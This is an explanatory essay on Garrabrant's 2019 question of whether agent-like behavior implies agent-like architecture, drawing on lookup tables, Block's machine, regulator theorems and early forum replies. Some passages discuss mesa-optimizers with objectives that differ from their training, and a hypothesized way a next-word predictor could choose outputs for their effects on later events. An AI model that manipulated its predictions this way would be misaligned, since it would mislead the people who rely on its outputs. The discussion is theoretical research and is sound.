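# Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture? Scott Garrabrant's 2019 question and the first replies

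## Lookup tables and the workshop where the question was posed

In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether anything that behaves like an agent must have the internal workings of an agent, or must at least owe its behavior to something that does. Garrabrant was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe artificial intelligence. "Agent" roughly means here anything that acts to bring about some outcome.

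Two chess programs could make identical moves in every possible game. One plans by working out where each legal move could lead and playing the move with the best prospects. The other only looks up its moves in an enormous table that already holds a reply to every position. The programs have the same behavior (what they do in response to what happens) but different architectures (the internal workings that produce the behavior).

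Agent-like behavior means acting across varied circumstances in ways that bring about a particular kind of outcome, such as checkmate. The exact definition is one of the things Garrabrant left open. Agent-like architecture means having the internal workings of an agent, which might resemble those of the planning program. That program has a goal, a world model and a search. The world model is an internal representation of the environment that can predict what actions will lead to. The search finds, among many possible outputs, one that meets a stated condition, in this case that the move should lead toward a win. The table program searches only in the trivial sense that it must find the right line of its table.

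The two programs share a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each history of observations, however the rule is implemented. A giant lookup table, or GLUT, is a policy written out in full. It stores an output for every possible input and computes nothing else.

The difference matters mainly because people can never observe a system in every situation, and knowing its architecture helps them predict what it will do in the situations they haven't seen. Suppose an engineer has watched a program play a thousand games and wants to know what it will do in a new position. If the program plans, the engineer can expect it to look for a winning move there too. The thousand games offer much less assurance if the program reads from a table, because each entry is independent of the others and the next one could be a blunder.

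*Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, connects this to AI safety. Developers usually train a machine learning system until it reaches some level of performance, which measures only its behavior. If agent-like behavior reliably came with agent-like architecture, that measurement would also bound how agent-like the system's architecture is. If it did not, there could be systems that perform well across a wide range of environments without being agents. Dovetail would welcome that result because it assumes agents are more dangerous than other systems.

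### The writing day

Garrabrant posed the question at the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 in Bodega Bay, California. MIRI held the program with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) describes the program as an extended retreat for mathematicians and programmers who wanted to make technical progress on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

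On Thursday 22 August, the organizers gave attendees the whole day to write up their ideas and post them to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists the resulting posts, including Garrabrant's question. Participants wrote 34 posts in less than 24 hours, according to *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2*. Garrabrant's post is dated 23 August in Coordinated Universal Time, but it was still the evening of the 22nd in California. MIRI's September newsletter listed it among new posts by staff and interns.

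The same day, Vojta Kovařík sorted several architectures by how "agenty" they felt, in a list that *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2* reprints. The agenty side had Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by sampling many possible continuations, and the textbook AI agent with a world model and a planning algorithm. The other side had a lookup table, a hard-coded sequence of actions and a random generator. The list contains only intuitions, without arguments, but it shows why lookup tables are the natural test case for Garrabrant's question. They seem to be the clearest example of a non-agent, yet they can reproduce any agent's behavior.

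The question also grew out of MIRI's research on embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a player outside a video game. Real agents are part of the world they act on. They are smaller than that world, are made of the same kind of parts, and have to reason about themselves as part of it.

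One of the four subproblems that Demski and Garrabrant describe concerns searches that find new agents by accident. A search through a rich enough space of possible solutions may find something that itself searches for solutions, and its objective may differ from that of the original search. If an outer process such as training or evolution produces a learned system that searches for ways to meet an objective, that system is called a mesa-optimizer. A link between behavior and architecture would matter here because training selects for behavior. If a certain behavior required an internal search, training hard enough for that behavior would produce a mesa-optimizer whether or not anyone wanted one.

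### Block's machine

By then, the lookup table had long been used as a thought experiment, mostly in arguments about intelligence. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) finds that the computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned it in passing in 1956, and credits the philosopher Ned Block with the first thorough analysis.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the view that intelligence is a matter of behavior alone. The best-known expression of this view is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the view as well as he could, by defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including ones that no judge happens to make. He then described a machine that has this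 capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In the construction, a very large team goes through them and records on tape every conversation in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way until the hour is up. In a variant, the team arranges the conversations as a branching tree with one prepared reply to each possible remark. McDermott points out that game theorists call such a tree a pure strategy, a complete plan for one side of a game.

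Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team had already thought of it and put it on the tape. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He claimed only that at least one kind of processing, the kind in his machine, rules intelligence out. He allowed that Martians who behaved as people do but had quite different psychological mechanisms could still be intelligent, and he thought denying this was chauvinism.

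An obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test uses about a hundred of them. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only needs to be logically possible. That is a fair reply in a dispute over what "intelligence" means, but it would not work for a claim about programs that could actually exist.

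Block also compared the machine, whose apparent intelligence comes from its programmers, to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant but aren't evidence of his own ability. Block considers the lookup machine unintelligent because its processing is elementary, however, not because its intelligence is borrowed. He adds in a footnote that a machine with equally elementary processing would be just as stupid if it were produced by "a cosmic accident", with no programmers involved.

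The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says that many people regard this example, known as "Blockhead", as a knockdown objection to the test. One opponent of this objection, Ben-Yami, accepts in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior, so we would not need to examine its inner processes to show that it is unintelligent.

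McDermott objected to the idea that a team would write all the table's replies. Suppose that cognitive science one day yields a working computer model of a person. Automatic program transformations, like those used to make software run faster, could then turn the model into a table without anyone thinking up a single answer. McDermott argued that people should grant the optimized version whatever mental states they would grant the model, so nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand. The argument may or may not be persuasive about minds, but it gives less support to the claim that the table has an agent-like architecture in the narrower sense of a world model and a search, since the model it was derived from ran both and the finished table runs neither.

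### Where the table came from

That ancestor became central to a different line of thought. In February 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded MIRI, wrote on a mailing list that a giant lookup table with no mind could "maximize anything a computational mind can". Hal Finney (1997), in *PHIL/AI*, replied that the telephone on his desk could hold an intelligent conversation in English, yet nobody takes a telephone to be intelligent, because the person at the other end does the talking. Someone could make a conversational table by running every possible conversation through a conscious program and recording its answers. Finney called such a table a channel into the past, because anyone who used it would really be talking to that program.

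Block had made a similar comparison with a two-way radio, and had noticed that it fails because the person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering, while the people who fill in a table never hear from the judge. Only the table has the capacity to respond.

Eleven years after Finney's message, Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) developed the telephone idea into a longer argument. GAZP stands for the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle. In philosophy, zombies are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Yudkowsky's preceding essay, *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle*, holds that whatever "consciousness" refers to must, among other things, cause people's talk about consciousness. A lookup table that discusses its inner life seems to contradict this principle, since it produces such talk apparently without being conscious.

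Small lookup tables are ordinary programming tools. One that gives the product of any two numbers from 1 to 100 needs 10,000 entries. A table for conversation would be far larger. *GAZP vs. GLUT* considers exchanges of twenty remarks, each ten words long, in Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. With 850 choices for each of the 200 words, there are 850^200, or about 7.6 × 10^585, possible exchanges. A table that replaced a whole human brain would be too large to fit in the universe. Yudkowsky set the size problem aside for the sake of argument and asked how anyone could have obtained such a table, given that almost every way of filling one in produces nonsense.

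Someone most likely made the table by running a full specification of a human brain on every possible input and writing down the outputs. If so, the table contains statements about consciousness because a conscious process once produced them, and it is no more puzzling than a cellphone that transmits a person's words about consciousness.

A philosopher might answer that the table came from a random source. Yudkowsky treated this as equivalent to writing down every possible table and drawing one from a bin. The bin would hold far more tables than any table has entries, since ten yes-or-no entries allow 1,024 tables and each further entry doubles the number. So if the table drawn talks like a person, something must have selected it. A procedure that could reliably recognize the right table would probably be conscious itself, and the table would again be like a cellphone, one step further from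 its source.

The philosopher then insists that someone reached into the bin with no method and pulled out the right table by pure chance. Yudkowsky replied that the selection now happens outside the story. The philosopher, who is conscious, picked this table out of all the possible ones by stipulating what it does. Anyone who imagines what the table would say next is also using a conscious brain to fill in the answer.

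This last step is the weakest of the three if read as a claim about what could exist. Stipulating an event does not cause it, and a lucky draw remains possible, however unlikely. Yudkowsky concedes this in *GAZP vs. GLUT*. He thought a table really drawn by luck would not be conscious, because consciousness has to involve more than inputs and outputs. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect a conscious source behind any such table one comes across, but it does not prove that every possible table has one.

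Readers raised difficulties at once. Several were willing to call the table conscious. One, writing as Psy-Kosh, asked why the same reasoning would not also attribute a humanlike AI's consciousness to the process that made the AI, rather than to the AI itself. Block had answered a version of this complaint by saying that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems has its own intelligence, whoever built it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Julian Morrison gave a counterexample from nature. Morrison argued that life began by luck, evolution supplied the rest of the improbability, and conscious beings came out of it with no mind at the start. Morrison concluded that the process requires an optimizer or enough time for luck, but not necessarily a mind.

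That objection matters here because Yudkowsky's essay is about consciousness, not agency. A thing could pursue outcomes effectively without any inner experience, and the argument about the bin doesn't show that a table's source must have had a goal, a world model or a search. Evolution is a problem for the claim that consciousness lies behind every conscious-seeming thing, but it might support the corresponding claim about agents if natural selection counts as a kind of search. In 2019 Garrabrant also looked to the table's source, but for agent-like architecture rather than consciousness.

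## What Garrabrant asked in August 2019

Garrabrant began by saying that the question was not well specified, because it was unclear what "agent-like behavior" and "agent-like architecture" should mean. He suggested that it might be better to look for definitions of the two terms under which the behavior does imply the architecture, as long as the resulting claim is useful and stays close to what the original question was after.

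Garrabrant mostly thought the answer was no. But a true version of the claim would be very useful, and even a failed attempt to find one might help people work out what the terms should mean. Dovetail later added that a proof of any version would be a fairly strong argument that the definition of an agent used in it is natural.

### Where the architecture may lie

Garrabrant argued that a lookup table that plays perfect chess is not a direct counterexample to the claim, because the only way to produce such a table may be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. A program that prints every possible table doesn't refute the claim either, because picking out the one that plays perfect chess may take an agent-like architecture.

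Garrabrant therefore gave a longer version of the conjecture. If you see a program that behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in at least one of these places:

- the program itself, as with a chess program that plans its moves
- the program's causal history, meaning everything that led to its existing as it does, as when a planning program worked out the entries of a table
- the process that brought the program to your attention, as when someone picked the table out of a complete printout

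The post sets no limit on the program's size and does not mention compression. It allows even a table too big to fit in the universe, so Garrabrant's answer depends entirely on where the table came from.

Taken literally, the longer conjecture is trivially true of almost every program, because people write and notice programs, and people presumably have agent-like architecture. To be informative, the conjecture has to mean that the architecture is responsible for the agent-like behavior. Garrabrant's treatment of the tables suggests this condition, but the post doesn't state it. Even with the condition, an engineer could conclude from a proof only that an agent is involved somewhere, not whether it is the program about to go into use or the engineer.

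### A table with 2,046 rows

A small example shows how much the search or the pointing has to contribute. Suppose that at each of ten steps a program receives one bit and answers with one bit. Its answer may depend on everything it has received so far, so a full table needs a row for every possible history. There are two histories after the first step, four after the second, and so on up to 1,024 after the tenth, which makes 2,046 rows. Each row holds a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^2046 possible tables, a number with 616 digits.

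Given enough time, a few lines of code could print every table by counting upward in binary and treating each number as a table's contents. This code has no goal and no world model. But picking out one table requires giving its position in the list, which takes 2,046 bits, as many as writing out the table's answers. The code therefore doesn't make the table any easier to specify, because all the information that distinguishes it from the others comes from whatever chose it.

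Usually more than one table behaves like an agent. Suppose a fraction 2^-k of the tables do. For example, if the goal fixes the answer in 100 rows and leaves the other rows free, then k is 100, and a table picked at random has about one chance in 10^30 of behaving like an agent. A process that reliably produces an agent-like table must narrow the choice by a factor of 2^k, so it must supply about k bits of information.

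This supports half of Garrabrant's reply. If agent-like tables are rare, something has to account for one that turns up, as Yudkowsky had argued about tables drawn from a bin, but that something need not be an agent. Suppose the goal is to answer each bit with the same bit. Only one of the 2^2046 tables does this in every case, so k is 2,046. Yet the rule "copy the latest bit" fills in the whole table without a world model or a search. No person has to choose that rule, because it is so short that a process trying short rules at random would soon find it. The k bits measure how much the rule narrows the choice of table, and a very simple rule can narrow it a great deal.

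Trial and error would also work. The procedure starts with random entries, changes one row at a time, and keeps each change only if it raises the table's average score over all 1,024 input sequences. After one pass through the 2,046 rows, every entry is right, and each trial has supplied one bit: whether the score rose or fell. The procedure involves search and something like a goal, but it tests each change without predicting its effect. Whether that counts as agent-like architecture depends on how loosely one defines a world model, and natural selection raises the same difficulty.

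### Correlation and causation

Garrabrant was hoping for a "pseudo-theorem" similar to either of two other claims. One is that correlation really does imply causation.

A correlation between two things does not show that one causes the other, but unless it is a coincidence, it needs some explanation. One thing may cause the other, as rain causes wet streets. The two may have a common cause, as when rain brings out umbrellas and wets the streets. Or the correlation may come from how someone selected the cases. If a college admits only applicants who are good students or good athletes, the two talents will tend to be negatively correlated among its students even if they are unrelated in the population.

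The post doesn't develop the comparison, but one can match these options to the three places where the architecture may lie. An agent-like program's actions suit its environment, and this fit needs explaining. If the program plans, its own workings cause the fit directly. If an engineer who understood the environment filled in a table, the fit comes from the engineer's knowledge, which resembles a common cause. If someone picked the table from a complete printout, the fit comes from selection. This mapping is an interpretation, and Garrabrant may have had something looser in mind.

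### The good regulator theorem

Garrabrant's other comparison was with the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. They thought this made model-making compulsory for engineers rather than optional. They also thought the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, insofar as it keeps its owner alive efficiently.

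In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. At an airport, the regulator would be the control tower, and the state would include the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

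To prove this, suppose that in some state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could make the outcomes less spread out by shifting its choices toward whichever outcome is more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator takes only one of these actions in each state. Its action is therefore a fixed function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They acknowledged that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, but called these unnecessarily complex.

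A lookup table contains a fixed function from states to actions. By this definition, the table is a model of whatever it controls, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish it from a planner.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes a similar complaint. A regulator that passes on its input unchanged could count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the complete state of the system, so it has nothing to infer. Wentworth showed that the theorem doesn't need this assumption, but his version still proves only that the simplest optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first estimates the state and then acts on the estimate, and the regulator need not estimate anything internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also classes both versions as results about behavior that don't establish anything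 about structure on their own.

Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives an even simpler example. The ground around a golf hole slopes so that the ball goes in whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and since a constant is a function of anything, the putter counts as a model of where the hole is.

Wentworth then described conditions under which an optimal regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives some information early and has to store what it will need later, when more information determines its task. The store must be as small as possible. The tasks must also be varied enough that whenever two early observations justify different beliefs about the system, at least one task requires different actions.

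The store's contents must then differ between two observations exactly when those observations justify different beliefs. A task might depend on any such difference, and recording any other difference would waste space. So the contents correspond exactly to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the states of the system after the early observations, which makes the store a far better candidate for a model than a putter at 63 degrees.

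This is much closer to what Garrabrant wanted, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues the same kind of result for agents that are not perfectly optimal. But Wentworth's argument assumes a penalty for storing more information, which the 2019 post doesn't, and it covers only the world model. A regulator could meet all the conditions and still look up its final action in a table indexed by what it had stored.

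In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the theorem that holds for every good regulator, but they loosened what it means to have a model. They treat the agent and its environment as two connected machines, and an observer decides which combinations of their states are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable combinations that the pair never leaves once inside it.

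The observer can then interpret the agent, when it is in a certain internal state, as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input.

However, the model may be trivial. The theorem covers a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in, but it also covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the model is partly the observer's choice of interpretation. The theorem is therefore a poor answer to Garrabrant's question, because an architecture shared by doorstops and detectives gives an engineer little help in predicting what an unfamiliar system will do.

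### Circular definitions and Rice's theorem

Garrabrant's claim is true by definition if agent-like behavior means behavior that only an agent-like architecture can produce. Garrabrant said the challenge is to keep the claim from being vacuous. If the architecture has to be in the program itself, no behavior over a limited time would qualify as agent-like under this definition, because a large enough table can reproduce it. Conant and Ashby had seen a similar danger in their own subject, where "model" could be defined in so many ways that one could assert almost anything and then adjust the definitions to make it true.

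With this in mind, Garrabrant restated the problem. He asked whether there is a nonempty class of architectures, reasonably described as agent-like, that one can specify equally well by function (what the programs do) or by syntax (what their code looks like).

This seemed to Garrabrant to clash with the spirit of Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given property that depends only on what they compute. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none have.

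To see why, suppose a checker could always tell from a program's code whether the program behaves like an agent. For any program P, a second program can run P and then, if P finishes, play expert chess. This second program behaves like an agent only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can determine this for every P.

If a class of agent-like programs could be defined by behavior and, equivalently, by features that a checker could read off the code, then reading the code would be enough to determine whether any given program has that behavior. Rice's theorem rules this out.

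The theorem doesn't apply to programs with a guaranteed time limit. In the ten-step example, a checker could run the program on all 1,024 input sequences. The theorem also allows a check that flags every agent but also flags some programs that aren't agents, and the claim that behavior implies architecture requires only such a check. The theorem is a problem only for the stronger claim that the two definitions pick out exactly the same programs.

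Garrabrant suggested that the claim might have a chance if it were probabilistic and referred to the program's entire causal history. The post doesn't explain how these changes might help, but the reasons are fairly clear. A probabilistic claim can tolerate contrived exceptions, such as a chess program that first waits for an unrelated calculation to finish, as long as they are rare. Referring to causal history might help because Rice's theorem concerns only the program, and two identical tables can have different histories, one worked out by a planner and the other drawn at random.

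When Wentworth restated the problem in 2022, he rejected a disproof he expected people to offer, which models the agent and its environment as arbitrary programs and cites Rice's theorem. Real agents and environments, he argued, are not arbitrary programs. One could similarly "prove" that learning is impossible because some very general class of functions would take exponentially many examples to learn. People and machines do learn, because the world has more structure than that. For instance, information travels at a finite speed, and physical laws are the same everywhere. Wentworth concluded that a disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof, because it has to rule out every framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a proof can use any one of them.

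His reply shows why Rice's theorem isn't a quick refutation of the claim. But it gives no reason to believe the claim, since the structure of the real world might favor agents that aren't built from a model and a search.

### The tentative definition

Toward the end of the post, Garrabrant offered one possible definition of agent-like architecture: a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that will lead to the goal according to the model. The planning chess program would qualify. Garrabrant added that many of these words would need further definition.

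A world model might be something with high "logical mutual information" with the environment. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. "Logical" presumably extends the idea to facts that are fixed but that nobody has worked out yet, such as the output of a program no one has run. The post gives no way to measure logical mutual information.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, later proved a probabilistic result along these lines, which implies that successful regulation is evidence that the world and the regulator share information. He compares the world's output with the regulator switched on and off, measuring each output by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. If switching the regulator on shortens that program by n bits, then the upper limit on the probability of the world-regulator pair roughly halves for every bit by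 which their shared information falls short of n.

But a table filled in with good answers could also share a lot of information with its environment, so shared information would not distinguish tables from planners. Ruffini also calls the regulator a planner only in an "as-if" sense. Any deterministic regulator has some rule that turns its history into actions, but he doesn't claim that it solves an optimization problem internally.

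Excluding the table therefore depends largely on what "search" means, and Garrabrant expected that a definition general enough to include everything that should count would be hard to find. Too broad a definition would include even the table program's trivial search for the right row. The post also does not define a goal or explain what it would take for a model to believe that an output leads to one. Garrabrant left the choice of definition to the reader ("Do whatever makes the theorem true") and allowed that a completely different definition of agent-like architecture might work better.

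## The first replies

Garrabrant's question drew eight comments, according to Pace's list of posts from the writing day, and two were Garrabrant's own. Most of the others proposed or tested definitions, because the post had left them open.

### The wasp and its ancestors

One respondent asked about the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time. In the popular story, the wasp paralyzes a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the edge of her burrow, goes in alone to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. The experimenter can repeat this forty times, and the wasp never pulls the cricket straight in.

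The routine brings about a particular outcome, but the wasp doesn't seem to plan it. The respondent asked whether to say that the wasp is not an agent or that it is part of a larger agent that includes evolution. That larger agent would have searched in the places where ancestral wasps lived, and those places would have been its world model.

The respondent thought a version of the claim would then be true, provided that a world model can be anything that shares information with the environment and search can be any process that yields information about outcomes. The goal, survival, would belong to evolution, whatever the wasp appears to be pursuing. The respondent cited the "no free lunch" principle that no search method beats the others on average over all possible problems. A method that does well must therefore be suited to the problems it faces, so reliably getting a specific outcome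 requires information about that outcome.

The part about information is easy to quantify. Suppose wasps could live in any of 1,024 equally likely habitats, each requiring a different routine. A routine unconnected to the habitat has one chance in 1,024 of suiting it. If routines suit their habitats nine times out of ten, Fano's inequality implies that a wasp's routine carries at least 8.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify its habitat. As with the agent-like tables, something must have supplied those bits.

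Whether that something was a search depends on how "search" is defined, and the respondent defines it very loosely. By this definition, pouring metal into a mold to cast a key counts as a search, because the pouring gives the key the right shape to open its lock.

Garrabrant wanted a definition of agent-like architecture broad enough to include evolution, but suggested that there might be a spectrum, where evolution alone might not produce much more than wasp-like behavior and anything beyond that might require a mesa-optimizer. Garrabrant also agreed that specific outcomes require information, and asked whether the respondent could make the argument feel more like a formal proof, but nobody in the thread did so.

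Real wasps are less rigid than the story suggests. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre repeated the trick forty times on one wasp, but in another colony, after two or three trials, a wasp took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbors sooner or later did the same. The next day, in a different place, the trick worked every time. Later observers also found that many digger wasps stop inspecting after a few trials. The popular version left these results out. NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps reports that in a related species, some wasps repeat the routine, some abandon the nest and some simply drag the prey in.

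These findings don't refute Garrabrant's suggestion, because a little flexibility doesn't require a world model or a search. A rule such as "after three inspections, skip the next one" would produce what Fabre saw in the second colony. But the findings do make it less clear what "wasp-like behavior" means, since it could be endless repetition or a routine that changes with experience.

Keijzer also reports Fabre's conclusion that instincts were perfectly adapted to natural conditions but could not cope with artificial ones. This fits Garrabrant's suggestion better. Fabre rejected evolution, but natural selection would explain the pattern, because it can only tune a response to situations that earlier wasps met often, and they rarely met artificial ones. An animal that succeeds in situations unlike any its ancestors faced must be working out part of its response itself.

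### Four ingredients

Another respondent defined agent-like behavior as taking actions that are more likely than chance to bring about a consequence that someone could specify in advance. The definition deliberately includes bacteria. According to the respondent, anything that behaves this way needs at least:

- information about the world, or at least about its surroundings
- information about how its own actions affect the world
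- an ability to use this information to choose actions that make the consequence more likely
- a tendency to carry out those actions

The information can come from experience or reasoning, but it can also be built into the design, as in a bacterium or a giant lookup table. The result of the choosing can be built in too. A table that plays perfect chess therefore has all four ingredients, and nobody needs to look for them in its history. But the planning program also has all four, so an engineer who found them in an unfamiliar program still couldn't tell whether it was a table or a planner.

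The respondent found the claim almost trivial, like saying the same thing in two ways. Something that shared no information with its world could act effectively only if its actions would work just as well in a random location of a random universe. The respondent wondered whether contracting one's own muscle might be such an action.

Someone then asked whether the definition covered the behavior of a star. The respondent wanted to exclude stars, and argued that saying "stars shine" is like painting a target around an arrow that has already landed, because one names the outcome after seeing what the star does. For bacteria, one could name the spread of their genes as the outcome before observing what they do. The respondent added that "more likely than chance" implies a range of possible behaviors, with different ones leading to the same consequence in different circumstances.

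This probably doesn't exclude stars. When fusion in the core of a star like the Sun slows, the core contracts and heats up until fusion recovers. When fusion speeds up, the core expands and cools. A physicist could specify steady brightness as the outcome in advance, and the star would reach it by different routes. One could add conditions, but the respondent admitted that each step toward precision brought the "theorem" closer to "X=X".

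The respondent's main doubt was about the word "architecture", which usually suggests obvious parts of a program that someone probably put there on purpose. One example was self-supervised learning, in which developers hide parts of the data and train a system to predict what is missing, as with language models that predict the next word. Such a system has information about the world by design, and the ability to choose comes more or less incidentally. The respondent argued that knowledge of how its outputs affect the world, and a tendency to act on that knowledge, can arise as side effects even though nobody designs them in.

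*Self Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* gives an argument of this kind. Suppose a system predicts that X is likely to be the next word and that some later event Y is unlikely, then infers that outputting X would cause Y. It should raise its estimate of Y. If it mistakenly lowers its estimate of X instead, it is selecting its output partly for the output's effects, although nobody gave it a goal beyond prediction.

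A commenter objected that training adjusts a system only toward the data it observes, so it would select against any tendency to give a less accurate answer now in order to make later data more predictable. The post's author replied that the tendency could be a by-product of skills that training rewards, such as guessing the wider context of a passage. Another commenter still wasn't convinced that training would encourage strategic behavior. The author had labeled the post as brainstorming, and it contains no experiment, so it describes only a possible way for the ingredients to appear.

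If it does happen, the code that trains the system will contain no planner, even though the trained system can act somewhat like one. Garrabrant hoped to specify agent-like programs by what their code looks like, and this would make that harder. It wouldn't refute the weaker claim that agent-like workings must exist somewhere, perhaps in the system's learned parameters. The respondent also asked what the "architecture" of a bacterium would be, and nobody answered.

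### Short proofs

A third respondent offered only a conjecture: "Every short proof of agentic behavior points out agentic architecture." The respondent did not explain it and nobody replied, so what follows is an interpretation.

The conjecture seems to change the question from what a program must contain to what someone must mention to show that it works. Someone proving that the planning chess program wins whenever it can would show that its model matches the rules of chess, that its search covers every continuation, and that it plays a move only if the search finds that the move leads to a win. They would therefore mention the world model, the search and the goal.

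One could prove the same about a table by checking every row. Such a proof doesn't require the table to contain a world model or search, but it is at least as long as the table. With a hundred steps instead of ten, the table of one-bit answers would have about 2.5 × 10^30 rows. If the conjecture didn't require the proof to be short, a table checked this way would refute it.

A table may still have a short proof if one knows where it came from. The proof might rest on the facts that a correct planner worked out the entries and that someone copied them accurately. The agent-like architecture would then be in the table's causal history, one of the places that Garrabrant's longer conjecture allows. A table that turned out right by luck is a problem for any claim based on causal history, but it would usually have no short proof, so the conjecture would not apply to it.

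The game of Nim, however, is a problem for the conjecture. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. A program can play perfectly by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and always leaving an even number of ones in every column. The opponent's next move makes the count odd in at least one column, and the program can then make every count even again. Taking the last object leaves every count even, so only the program can do it.

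That is a complete proof that the program wins from any position in which a win is possible on its turn. It is short, covers heaps of any size, and involves no search through future moves. Someone could defend the conjecture by saying that Nim is too narrow for winning at it to count as agentic behavior, but that defense needs a definition of agentic behavior, which nobody in the thread supplied. Someone could also say that the architecture belongs to the mathematician who found the rule, but that goes beyond the proof, which doesn't involve the mathematician.

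The conjecture would also say nothing about a program whose behavior nobody can prove briefly, and this may include most large trained networks.

### Self-modifying tables and SAT solvers

The remaining respondent made several brief points, including that an agent-like table might arise without an agent-like search if the table modified itself. But a table that rewrites its entries in response to results is closer to a learning program than to a giant lookup table.

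The respondent also asked whether a SAT solver would satisfy Garrabrant's tentative definition of agent-like architecture. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and searches for a way to make it true. For "A or B, but not both", it could answer that A is true and B is false. Its goal is to satisfy the formula, but whether it has a world model depends on what the formula describes. Engineers can write a planning problem as a formula that describes the starting situation, the effects of each possible action and the desired result. Any solution is then a plan. The formula acts as the world model, and together with the solver it meets the tentative definition fairly well. If the formula doesn't describe any situation, the solver still searches but has no world model.

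The respondent also noted that some people distinguish between believing that an output will achieve a goal and verifying that it has. A SAT solver can check its answer against the formula with certainty, but the plan may still fail if the formula misdescribes the world.

### The ant colony

Vojta Kovařík's list of "agenty" and "non-agenty" architectures comes from the post *Deconfuse Yourself about Agency*. The post discusses nearly the same conjecture as Garrabrant's question, but Pace places it before the question in the order of the day's posts, so it isn't a reply.

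Kovařík argued that the question "Is this an agent?" has no substance, and that one should instead ask whether an observer can predict the thing accurately by modeling it as some architecture the observer considers agenty. The observer measures accuracy by assigning probabilities to various events and comparing them with what happens. The same thing can pass this test for both an agenty architecture and a non-agenty one. For example, a rock rolling downhill obeys the laws of physics, but an observer can also predict it fairly well by supposing that it "wants to" get as low as possible. In the comments, Kovařík added that agent-like behavior therefore depends partly on the observer, while architecture is a fact about the thing itself.

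Kovařík then considered whether anything that behaves like an agent must physically contain an agent-like architecture, and answered no because of Q-learning. In its simplest form, this method keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every action, the program moves the relevant estimate toward the reward it has just received plus the best estimate for the new situation. This is a self-modifying table of the kind the respondent had suggested to Garrabrant. When training ends, the estimates stop changing and the program takes the action with the highest estimate, so it is then a lookup table that behaves intelligently.

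A fairly agenty process made this table, so Kovařík thought it better to ask whether there must be an agent-like architecture somewhere in the causal history. Kovařík again answered no, this time citing ant colonies, which behave like agents even though they were produced by evolution, a "non-agenty" process.

*A Phylogeny of Agents* explains why an ant colony looks goal-directed. Each ant obeys simple rules, such as following scent trails, leaving scent when carrying food and avoiding obstacles. If someone moves the food or blocks a path, the colony adapts because trails strengthen or fade depending on how successful they are.

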